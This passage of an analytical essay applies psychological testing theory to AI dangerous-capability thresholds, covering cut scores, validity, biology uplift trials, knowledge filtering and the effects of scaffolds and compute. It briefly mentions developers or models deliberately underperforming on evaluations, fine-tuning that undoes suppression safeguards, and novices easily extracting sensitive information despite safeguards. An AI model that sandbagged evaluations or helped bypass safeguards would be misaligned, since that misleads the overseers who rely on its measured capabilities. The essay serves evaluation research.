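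Restricted range is also a problem for AI, but in the opposite direction. Psychologists study a narrow group of employees and want to know about a wider group of applicants. AI researchers often study every model they can get, of all sizes, while regulators want to know about a few frontier models with similar scores. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.80 with success at a dangerous task across all models, and the scores of frontier models are only a third as spread out. Running the formula backwards gives a correlation of about 0.41 among the frontier models, so a benchmark with excellent published results can be mediocre for the comparisons a regulator has to make.

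### Setting a cut score

A capability threshold is what psychologists call a cut score, a point above which systems are treated differently from those below it. Licensing bodies often set cut scores by the Angoff method, in which a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. If the estimates for three questions are 90%, 60% and 30%, the pass mark is the sum, 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. Experts who license nurses can draw on their experience of working with many barely competent nurses, but a panel on biological weapons would have to guess, because nobody has knowingly worked with a model that is only just able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

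In the contrasting-groups method, testers give the test to people already known to be competent and people known not to be, then choose the score that best separates the two groups. Applying this method to AI requires some models that evaluators already know to be dangerous. Evaluators could instead test which models enable novices to complete a harmless laboratory procedure, but they would still need an argument that the same cutoff score applies to the dangerous procedure it stands in for.

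Whether to set a cut score for the total or for each skill is a separate choice. Messick notes that a total score lets good performance on some skills make up for poor performance on others, and suggests that minimum requirements for each skill might lead to better decisions. Averages of AI abilities have the same problem, because a model that is strong in laboratory biology but weak elsewhere can have a low average.

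Any cut score misclassifies some systems close to it. Suppose the threshold is 70, and a model's score typically varies by 3 points from one set of questions to another. A model whose long-run average is 73 will score below 70 about one time in six. If the developer can run the test five times and choose which result to report, the chance of at least one result below 70 rises to 58%. Regulators should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, or count the highest score.

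Two figures describe how often a test is wrong overall. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless systems it clears. If 2 of 20 models were dangerous and a test had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the average results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not dangerous | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
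| Total | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

The test flags about 3.4 models, of which 1.6 are dangerous. Although it correctly clears nine in ten harmless models, more than half of its alarms are false because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. If its errors on the two dangerous models are independent, there is also a 36% chance that it clears at least one of them.

If 10 of the 20 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 9 models, and 8 of them would be dangerous. As dangerous models become more common, an alarm is more likely to be correct, even if the test stays the same. A regulator who gets used to false alarms in the early years could be slow to notice when most alarms are real.

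Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but raises more false alarms. Suppose it raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 70%. The test would then miss 0.1 dangerous models on average instead of 0.4, but it would wrongly flag 5.4 harmless ones instead of 1.8. That is 3.6 extra false alarms to prevent 0.3 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. As with a threshold on the general factor, this favors the lower threshold if an alarm only leads to more testing. If an alarm halts development, the better choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much good the halted model would have done.

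A second test can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss dangerous models that the first test caught. Suppose evaluators give the flagged models another test that is equally accurate and makes independent errors, and they release any model that passes. Of the models still flagged, 88% would be dangerous, but the average number of dangerous models missed would rise from 0.4 to 0.72. A second test is safer if evaluators use it to choose safeguards for flagged models and don't treat a pass alone as enough to cancel the first alarm.

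### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) is the largest review of AI benchmarks by these standards. A team of 29 experts read papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning or safety. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. The team also found tasks and scoring methods that didn't support the conclusions drawn from them.

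A benchmark with these weaknesses can still show that one model is much better than another. The weaknesses matter more when a decision depends on a particular score. Without an estimate of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 69% is really below a 70% threshold. Without a clear definition of the capability being tested, a company and a regulator can agree on the score and disagree about whether the model has that capability. The review covered research benchmarks rather than dangerous capability evaluations, which companies often keep private, so it gives reason to be suspicious of those evaluations but doesn't show how good they are.

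In 2026, researchers studying dangerous capabilities had trouble with the later steps of Kane's argument. Anterola and colleagues had to make assumptions to get from a simulated cyberattack to real crime, and they set no number for biology. When it is unclear whether a company's threshold covers a model alone or a novice using it, evaluators can't begin to validate the threshold because they don't know which claim to check.

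Without waiting for better tests, a company could publish its own version of Kane's steps for each threshold, give the evidence for every step, and say where it relies on expert judgment. Outsiders could then challenge the weakest step, which is more productive than arguing about whether a benchmark is good in general.

### Where the analogy with human testing fails

Psychologists can test thousands of people, but a regulator might have only 20 frontier models to study. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 between a test and an outcome is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.77. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes a random sample of independent models. Frontier models aren't a random sample, and they aren't independent either, since five versions of one model are more like one person taking the test five times than like five people.

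The shortage is worst for dangerous models, which matter most. Suppose evaluators knew that two models were dangerous, and their test flagged both. Its observed sensitivity would be 100%, but a test that flags only 22% of dangerous models would flag both about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 80%, evaluators would need the test to flag 14 dangerous models out of 14. AI evaluators therefore have to assume a figure like the 80% in the example above, which a hospital can establish for a medical test.

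Human test-takers also usually want a high score, so psychologists have designed their precautions mainly for people who cheat to look more able than they are. On a dangerous capability evaluation, the developer or the model may try to score low. In Messick's terms, deliberate underperformance is a source of irrelevant difficulty, and it affects the systems that are most important to detect.

Validity evidence also goes out of date much faster for AI. Steel and Fariborzi describe labor markets that changed over decades, but AI developers can change how they train and deploy models within months. Evidence that a test predicted what chatbots could do may not apply to agents that work for days with tools. Evaluators would have to repeat their validity studies after every major change of method, and they would often have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold before the new studies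 were finished.

The biggest difference from human testing is that AI evaluators have no catastrophes to compare their scores with. Supervisors rate millions of employees, so psychologists can find out when a test predicts badly. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, and successful safeguards would prevent one. If a company puts strict safeguards on every model that crosses its threshold and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the models may never have been dangerous. Employers have a mild form of this problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. But an employer can hire a few low scorers to test the predictions, while no regulator could responsibly release a few suspected weapons-capable models for the same purpose.

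Messick recognized that testers sometimes can't compare scores with outcomes because samples are small, outcome measures are poor or scores fall in a narrow range. Testers then have to rely more on evidence about what the test measures and why that matters for the outcome. For AI, some of that evidence can come from smaller harms and harmless tasks. Evaluators could check whether cyber scores predict how often models succeed in authorized attacks on real companies' networks, and whether virology scores predict how much models help novices with safe procedures. Such studies would support inferring ability from scores, but predicting catastrophe from ability would still depend on a risk model that nobody has been able to test.

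## Whether knowledge should count

Tests of job knowledge predict people's performance at work somewhat better than tests of general ability do. Some researchers still prefer to leave knowledge out when they measure AI, because they want to know how well a system thinks, not how much text it has stored. System A, which is strong on facts but weak on unfamiliar puzzles, may be the most dangerous of the three imaginary systems if knowledge counts, but it looks almost harmless if knowledge is left out.

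### The case for leaving it out

Chollet discounts stored knowledge because a developer can supply it without making a system any better at learning. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a forum post that addresses danger specifically, divides every task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities. "Knowledge alone cannot lead to risk", according to the post, because information is inert unless someone or something can process or act on it. Physical capabilities are fairly easy to monitor. Nearly every dangerous act requires cognitive capabilities, so the post proposes setting thresholds on those.

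Researchers would begin with a list of risks and a list of 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities. For each combination of capabilities, they would ask which risks it might enable, regardless of what knowledge or physical capabilities those risks also require. Evaluators could then look for worrying combinations in a new model before it could carry out any dangerous task.

The author calls this 30 to 60 minutes' work and asks for criticism. The number of combinations grows quickly, from about 33,000 for fifteen capabilities to more than a quadrillion for fifty, and the author accepts that the analysis may prove intractable. A more serious problem is that ignoring knowledge makes almost any capable system look dangerous. A model that can reason and plan could help with nearly anything if it had the right facts, so this method would treat a model trained on no biology the same as one trained on virology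 journals.

One practical reason to distrust knowledge tests is also that a high score may not show knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

Another problem with counting knowledge is that many models now pass the tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a programming model that anyone can download. The model scored about as well as human experts on the text-only questions of a practical virology test, and other open models did as well or better. A threshold set at expert level on that test would include models that nobody designed for biology. Either dangerous knowledge is already widespread or the test is a poor guide to danger, and we can't tell which from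 the score.

### What the attacker lacks

A capability threshold has to reflect what a model and its user can do together. Knowledge may be harmless on its own, as reasoning is, but the user may lack only the knowledge. Many people who want to cause harm can already plan, follow instructions and do the physical work.

In Anterola and colleagues' formula, an attack succeeds only if every phase does. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of completing the phase that requires expert advice, and a model raises this to 60%. The whole attack becomes twelve times as likely to succeed, even if the model doesn't help with the other phases. System A might provide that advice even if it can't solve any new problems.

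A model that mainly supplies knowledge would add little for a professional virologist who already has it. Knowledge therefore matters more for a threshold on helping novices than for one on helping experts. How much it matters for novices depends on whether they could have found the knowledge without AI and whether they can use it.

### How knowledge and ability work together in people

Psychologists have studied this relationship with path analysis, which tests how well a proposed chain of causes would account for the correlations between several measurements. John Hunter did an influential analysis in 1983 with data from 14 studies and 3,264 people. *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents* (Ree, Carretta and Teachout, 1995) reports Hunter's finding that general ability mainly affected how much people knew about their jobs, and that this knowledge had a large effect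 on how well they did on samples of the work and on how supervisors rated them.

Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, added job experience to the analysis, using data on 1,474 people. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on work sample performance. Ability had a substantial effect on knowledge and a smaller direct effect on performance. *Models of Supervisory Job Performance Ratings* partly confirmed Hunter's chain among 4,362 US soldiers in nine jobs.

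Ree and colleagues followed 3,428 Air Force officers through a 53-week flying course. Their results allow a simple check on the idea that ability improves flying through knowledge. Ability correlated at 0.55 with what the trainees knew midway through the course, and that knowledge correlated at 0.56 with how well they flew the first of their two training aircraft. If ability helped only through this knowledge, it should correlate with flying at 0.55 × 0.56, or about 0.31. The actual correlation was 0.33, which leaves almost nothing for ability to explain directly.

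The trainees' prior knowledge of aviation helped them in their early test flights but had almost no effect on what they learned later. Ree and colleagues conclude that an air force with limited resources should test applicants' ability before their knowledge. That makes sense for an employer about to provide a year of teaching, but a would-be attacker has no such course unless an AI model can teach them instead.

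They also suggest why ability had no direct effect: military manuals and training lay out procedures in great detail. By that reasoning, stored knowledge would be most dangerous where a good written procedure exists, and reasoning would matter more when something went wrong that the procedure didn't cover.

Research on experts also supports counting knowledge. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviews studies of chess, music, medicine and other fields.

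- Across 19 studies of chess, cognitive ability correlated with skill at only 0.22. Measures specific to chess usually do much better, with a correlation of 0.68 in one study.
- Among 155 students who played poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the differences in skill. Working memory explained another 7%.
- When 67 people mapped the rocks in an area, those with better spatial ability made more accurate maps, but only if they knew relatively little geology.

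In the geology study, knowledge made up for weaker ability. But Hambrick and colleagues consider the evidence on experts hard to interpret, and many of the studies they review are small. Larger studies of ordinary jobs show that ability still predicts performance after ten years of experience. The evidence from humans therefore supports measuring knowledge along with ability, rather than knowledge alone.

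### Removing knowledge from a model

Path analysis infers causes from correlations, and researchers can't check the result by deleting a pilot's knowledge of aerodynamics. O'Brien and colleagues could do something similar with AI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

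The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology. They did no better than chance on a version of the test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear decline.

A model can also seem to lack knowledge because its developer has trained it to suppress what it knows. In earlier research, a few hundred steps of further training were usually enough to undo such safeguards, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. To find out whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is suppressing it, evaluators could therefore retrain a copy briefly and see whether the knowledge comes back.

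The experiment is a strong argument for counting knowledge when setting thresholds. A test of general ability would have given the filtered and unfiltered models nearly the same score, though only the unfiltered one could answer the dangerous questions. A developer who removed the hazardous material would get no credit for it under such a test.

When the team then gave the models 1,000 questions together with passages that contained the answers, the filtered models did well too. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defense or combination worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. A model could therefore appear safe on a knowledge test that provides no sources but become dangerous once someone gives it a few documents.

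However, the team wrote these questions so that a nonexpert with the passage could easily answer them. The result shows that the models could read an answer from a passage, but it doesn't show that they could work out a procedure from scattered sources. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the right document has less need for a model.

These were small, weak models, and the team tested them only on multiple-choice questions. A much stronger model might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from general science, which would make filtering less useful, but the experiment can't show how likely that is.

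### Outscoring virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure knowledge that textbooks leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a practical problem with a laboratory experiment and asks what might solve it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' specialties.

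Guessing is unlikely to work because the test-taker has to pick out all the correct statements from a list, and a random guess on a list of ten would be right about one time in a thousand. The experts used for comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. Since they could look up public facts and still did worse than the model, the test probably measures more than recall of those facts.

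But a model can beat most experts and still be wrong much of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which people averaged 40%. A model that scored 45% would beat that average while getting more than half the questions wrong. A novice would probably follow bad advice that an expert might notice.

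The model card also shows that the choice of test can determine whether models appear better or worse than experts at troubleshooting. Every model in the card beat the human average on a test of virology troubleshooting. But when OpenAI gave the same models 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures to answer in their own words, all of them scored below the median expert's 42%.

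### Trials with novices

A more direct way to test whether a model's knowledge helps people is to give some novices AI and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Researchers call the difference uplift. This measure leaves out anything a novice could easily have looked up.

Zhang and colleagues compared people working with and without AI on written and computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between the two. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer tasks either with AI or without it. People had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

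The models often did better alone than with a novice. The novices evidently failed to ask for the best help available or overruled good answers. There were few participants, but the effect was large.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, got a very different result in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose usual safety filters were off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. They had about 156 hours in the laboratory and no instruction beyond training in safety and AI use.

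| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

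The trial couldn't rule out a worthwhile benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. We can fairly conclude that these models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but they may still have helped.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and the research organization RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. They read the AI group's chats and laboratory notes. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if most people had failed for lack of practical skill.

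But many of the 56 had ordered extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who ordered anything, only 29 ended up with the right pieces and the right method. The other 31 had a plan that couldn't work, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 people had had a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the models people use now.

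### How scores can be high when uplift is small

The test results and the laboratory trial are compatible. An expert writes the questions in a virology test and includes the relevant details in the right technical terms. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never showed a model an image of their work. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so access to the knowledge was evidently not enough.

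Knowledge is also only one of the things a project requires. Suppose a project has one planning stage and two practical stages, and a novice with the internet has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage and 40% and 30% chances of getting through the practical ones. The chance of finishing is 6%. If a model raises the chance at the planning stage to 90% and doesn't affect the others, the chance of finishing rises to only 10.8%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about 8 people would finish with the model and 5 without it, a difference that luck could easily hide.

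Some of what the novices lacked may also be hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Even professional researchers, who use AI a great deal, get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

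Developers have begun to make tests that are more like this kind of work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI thinks existing tests may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Such a test should better measure how much practical help a model can give, but it still doesn't include the novice who has to describe the problem and carry out the advice.

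### Which kinds of knowledge to count

Different kinds of knowledge deserve different weight in a threshold, and public facts deserve the least. Everyone in the internet-only group had access to them, so a model adds danger only if it makes them easier to find, understand or trust. A high score for recalling facts is a reason to run a more realistic test, but it shouldn't trigger expensive safeguards by itself.

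People often cite tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down or teach, as the barrier that keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks alone, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes.

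Manual skill belongs to the user, so there is little point in testing a model for it, though a trial can measure whether the model helps people acquire it faster. A regulator shouldn't rely on a lack of manual skill to keep people safe, since more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells. Jia and colleagues are right about basic techniques, but completing the whole sequence was much harder.

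Expert judgment about failed experiments should count heavily. Experts can often explain it even if they rarely write it down, so a model can learn some of it and pass it on in conversation. A novice would otherwise need years or a mentor to acquire it. The Virology Capabilities Test is designed to measure this kind of knowledge, and models do well on it. It is still uncertain how much of this knowledge a novice could use in the lab.

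Knowing how to combine facts should count at least as much as knowing the facts themselves. The participants who had to assemble DNA could look up what each method did and examine every piece. Many still couldn't work out which pieces and method to use together, and more people failed for that reason than for lack of manual skill. This is the best evidence so far that a model's knowledge could make a practical difference, because models' advice was often wrong in 2025 and has since improved.

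Combining facts takes both knowledge and reasoning, so a rule that counted only one would be hard to apply. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman argues in a chapter for the OECD that the usual approach to testing human abilities is poorly suited to judging whether AI can replace people. He proposes sampling a variety of tests and tasks, and draws on professional certification exams. These exams test whether someone can do the work safely, without separating what they know from how well they think.

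Evaluators can measure how much a model depends on stored knowledge by giving it the same practical problems twice, once with no sources and once with the relevant public documents in the prompt. Suppose a model trained on filtered data solves 10% of the problems without the documents and 70% with them, while an unfiltered model solves 70% either way. The filter would protect only against users who don't know which documents to look for. A threshold should use the higher score unless the developer can show that dangerous users couldn't supply the documents, which is harder to show when search tools are available.

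## Whether memory and tools should count

A search tool can supply knowledge that a developer filtered out of a model, so evaluators have to decide what else the model may use before they can determine its capabilities. The same problem arises with long tasks, because the imaginary System C crosses a 10-hour threshold only with its tools.

An evaluator first has to decide what to test. It could be the bare model, which only takes in text and produces text; the model in a scaffold that lets it search the web, run programs, save notes and try again after a failure; or a person working with the whole system, as in the trials with novices. Adding parts doesn't always add ability. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models often did better alone than with a novice.

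What evaluators should test depends on who would cause the harm. An AI agent that breaks into networks by itself acts through a scaffold, the software that gives a model memory and tools, so evaluators should test the model in one. For a novice trying to grow a virus, they should test the novice and the system together. Hardly anyone would attack with a bare model, and even a thief who copied the weights would add tools before using the model. Testing the model without a scaffold is still useful for finding out where an ability comes from and what would happen if someone took a tool away.

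### Memory in people and in AI

Hendrycks and colleagues test three kinds of memory in their comparison of AI with a well-educated adult. Working memory holds information in active attention and updates it, as when someone puts three nonsense words in alphabetical order. Long-term storage keeps new information from recent experience, such as the name of a person met yesterday. Retrieval finds stored knowledge quickly and accurately. One retrieval question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

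Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Human ability | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time | It can hold a whole book, word for word |
| Long-term storage | Notes that the scaffold saves, or further training that changes the weights | Notes stay outside the model, and ordinary use doesn't change the weights |
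| Retrieval | Recalling facts from the weights, or searching notes and documents | The model may invent a fact, or the search may miss the right page |

Scaffolds can also let a model work on a task many times longer than its context window. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had each model summarize its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, then continue from the summary. With this method, the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

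### Is a substitute for memory really memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and they can make a system look more general than it is. They accept that a long context window can make up for missing storage, but they consider it inefficient and expensive, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They think search tools hide models' unreliable recall of facts from their weights and their lack of a memory that updates with experience. They suggest that a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the model works might be a better solution.

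Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue by contrast that human thinking can happen partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that people would call the rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

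Their best-known example is about memory. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. The philosopher Brie Gertler finds this claim about beliefs more contentious than their claim about processes such as rotating a shape.

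One could object that Otto can lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga can lose access to her memory too, for example by drinking too much, and that what counts is whether the information is there when the person needs it. They name four features that make Otto's notebook so much like a memory:

- He rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds there automatically.
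- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there. (They are less sure that this one is necessary.)

By these standards, they think the internet would usually fail.

A model might complete a simulated cyberattack in 5% of attempts without a search tool and 60% with one. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the higher figure a contortion. Clark and Chalmers might not count the search tool as part of the model's mind either. The model can always reach the tool, but it hasn't seen most of the pages the tool returns before and shouldn't trust them automatically. A file of the model's own notes would fit the four features much better.

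If attackers will have a search tool, the attack works 60% of the time, and a threshold has to use that figure whether or not the tool is part of a mind. The philosophical dispute matters for whether AI has human-like intelligence, which a danger threshold isn't meant to measure.

Both arguments are still useful to evaluators. Clark and Chalmers are right to ask how reliably the outside resource is available. A developer that runs the search tool on its own servers can filter it or switch it off, while anyone who downloads a model's weights can attach whatever tool they like. Hendrycks and colleagues show where substitutes are likely to fail. A model that passes a 20-hour test with the help of notes may lose track during a month-long attack, so evaluators shouldn't extrapolate from one to the other. Tools may also change what a general score means, since Krakauer links a shift in the general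 factor to models outsourcing their reasoning.

### Open books, calculators and extra time

Schools and examination boards have argued for decades about which aids to allow. In 2008, the psychologist Pooja Agarwal and colleagues had students study passages, then tested some with the text in front of them and others without it. The open-book group scored higher, but on a later test the two groups remembered about the same amount. The open-book score would therefore have been a poor guide to what students could do without the text, though it was a fair measure of what they could do with it.

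Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics in 2003. She found that students taught with calculators improved at both calculation and problem solving when they could use calculators in the test, but that results were mixed when they couldn't. Extra time is harder to judge. Stephen Sireci and colleagues concluded in 2005 that it helped students with disabilities most but also raised other students' scores. If a test isn't supposed to measure speed, that suggests the usual time limit was holding back both groups.

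Most decisions about whether to allow an aid in a test rest on the principle that an aid is fair if it replaces an ability the test isn't meant to measure. A calculator is fair in a physics exam but not in a test of mental arithmetic, and having someone read the questions aloud is fair in a science test but not in a reading test.

A danger threshold is meant to measure what someone can do in the world with the system, or what the system can do by itself. It isn't meant to measure whether the system remembers things as a human does, or whether it works quickly or alone. Tests should therefore allow any aid that an attacker could realistically get, since withholding it creates what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. System C counts as a 20-hour system and crosses the 10-hour threshold, unless its developer can show that attackers won't be able to get the tools or build equivalents.

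Some aids are unfair by the same principle. Evaluators shouldn't give a model hints that no attacker would have, or tell it that its answer is wrong if an attacker couldn't find that out. In a cyberattack, the attacker often can, because they either get into the network or don't. Someone growing a virus may wait days to find out that a step failed, and may never learn why.

A test of learning efficiency measures something different, so it needs different rules. If a model can look up the solution to a puzzle, its score no longer measures how well it learns.

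### How much scaffolds add

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a system's best performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested how much performance depends on the scaffold alone. It used five models and three scaffolds on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second made the model write a complete plan first. The third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress.

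On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most on those tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of its poor result. But other tests have also found large effects. Starace cites an experiment in which more thorough elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software problems from 33% to 62.2%. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also rose sharply in the scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves, a comparison that comes close to testing memory alone.

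METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is the main counterexample. It found that models did not do much better in commercial coding tools than in METR's usual general-purpose scaffolds, although critics had suspected they would. When METR resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the ReAct scaffold in about half of the samples (50.7%). GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The companies designed these tools for programmers who check in on the work, but no programmer does so in METR's tests.

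These results are consistent if a decent scaffold brings most of the benefit and a better one adds little. METR was replacing one good scaffold with another. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a much bigger change, from no tools to tools, after which models often pass tests they had failed. The pattern isn't dependable, though, since all three of Starace's scaffolds were reasonable designs.

Scaffolds seem to affect absolute scores more than rankings. Starace cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the systems stable. Stable rankings help buyers choose between models, but they are less useful to regulators because a threshold is an absolute level.

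### How much computation adds

Letting a model work for longer can also raise its score, even without new tools. Most tests cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), liken a low cap to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave six models much higher token limits and let them submit answers repeatedly.

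| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
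| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The mathematics figure is based on 12 problems, and models differed widely. On the two computing benchmarks, a larger budget adds little, mostly because the usual budget is already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget is tiny, yet a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

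The measured gains from repeated submissions are somewhat overstated. McFadyen and colleagues scored a model on its best submission, even when the model couldn't tell which one that was. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it didn't. A person who can't recognize the right answer among several would benefit even less. Repetition should therefore help a hacker, who can test each answer, more than a novice biologist, who may not be able to tell which is right.

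Token budget has its largest effects in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' time horizon on short cyber tasks, measured at 80% reliability, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. In AISI's data, agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for those that take an hour, and billions for those that take a week. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and thresholds tend to concern those tasks.

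AISI also has a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, which an agent has to attack in 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59%. AISI notes that this takes no technical skill from the operator, who only has to pay for more tokens.

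### Teams of agents

Developers can also set several agents to work on one problem. It is hard to tell how much the teamwork itself helps, because a team usually does more computing than a single agent. In the designs compared by *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), *n* agents working independently make *n* times as many calls to the model as one agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that in one earlier study, a team with a central coordinator averaged 27.7 turns per task and a single agent averaged 7.2, although the average amount of reasoning was the same.

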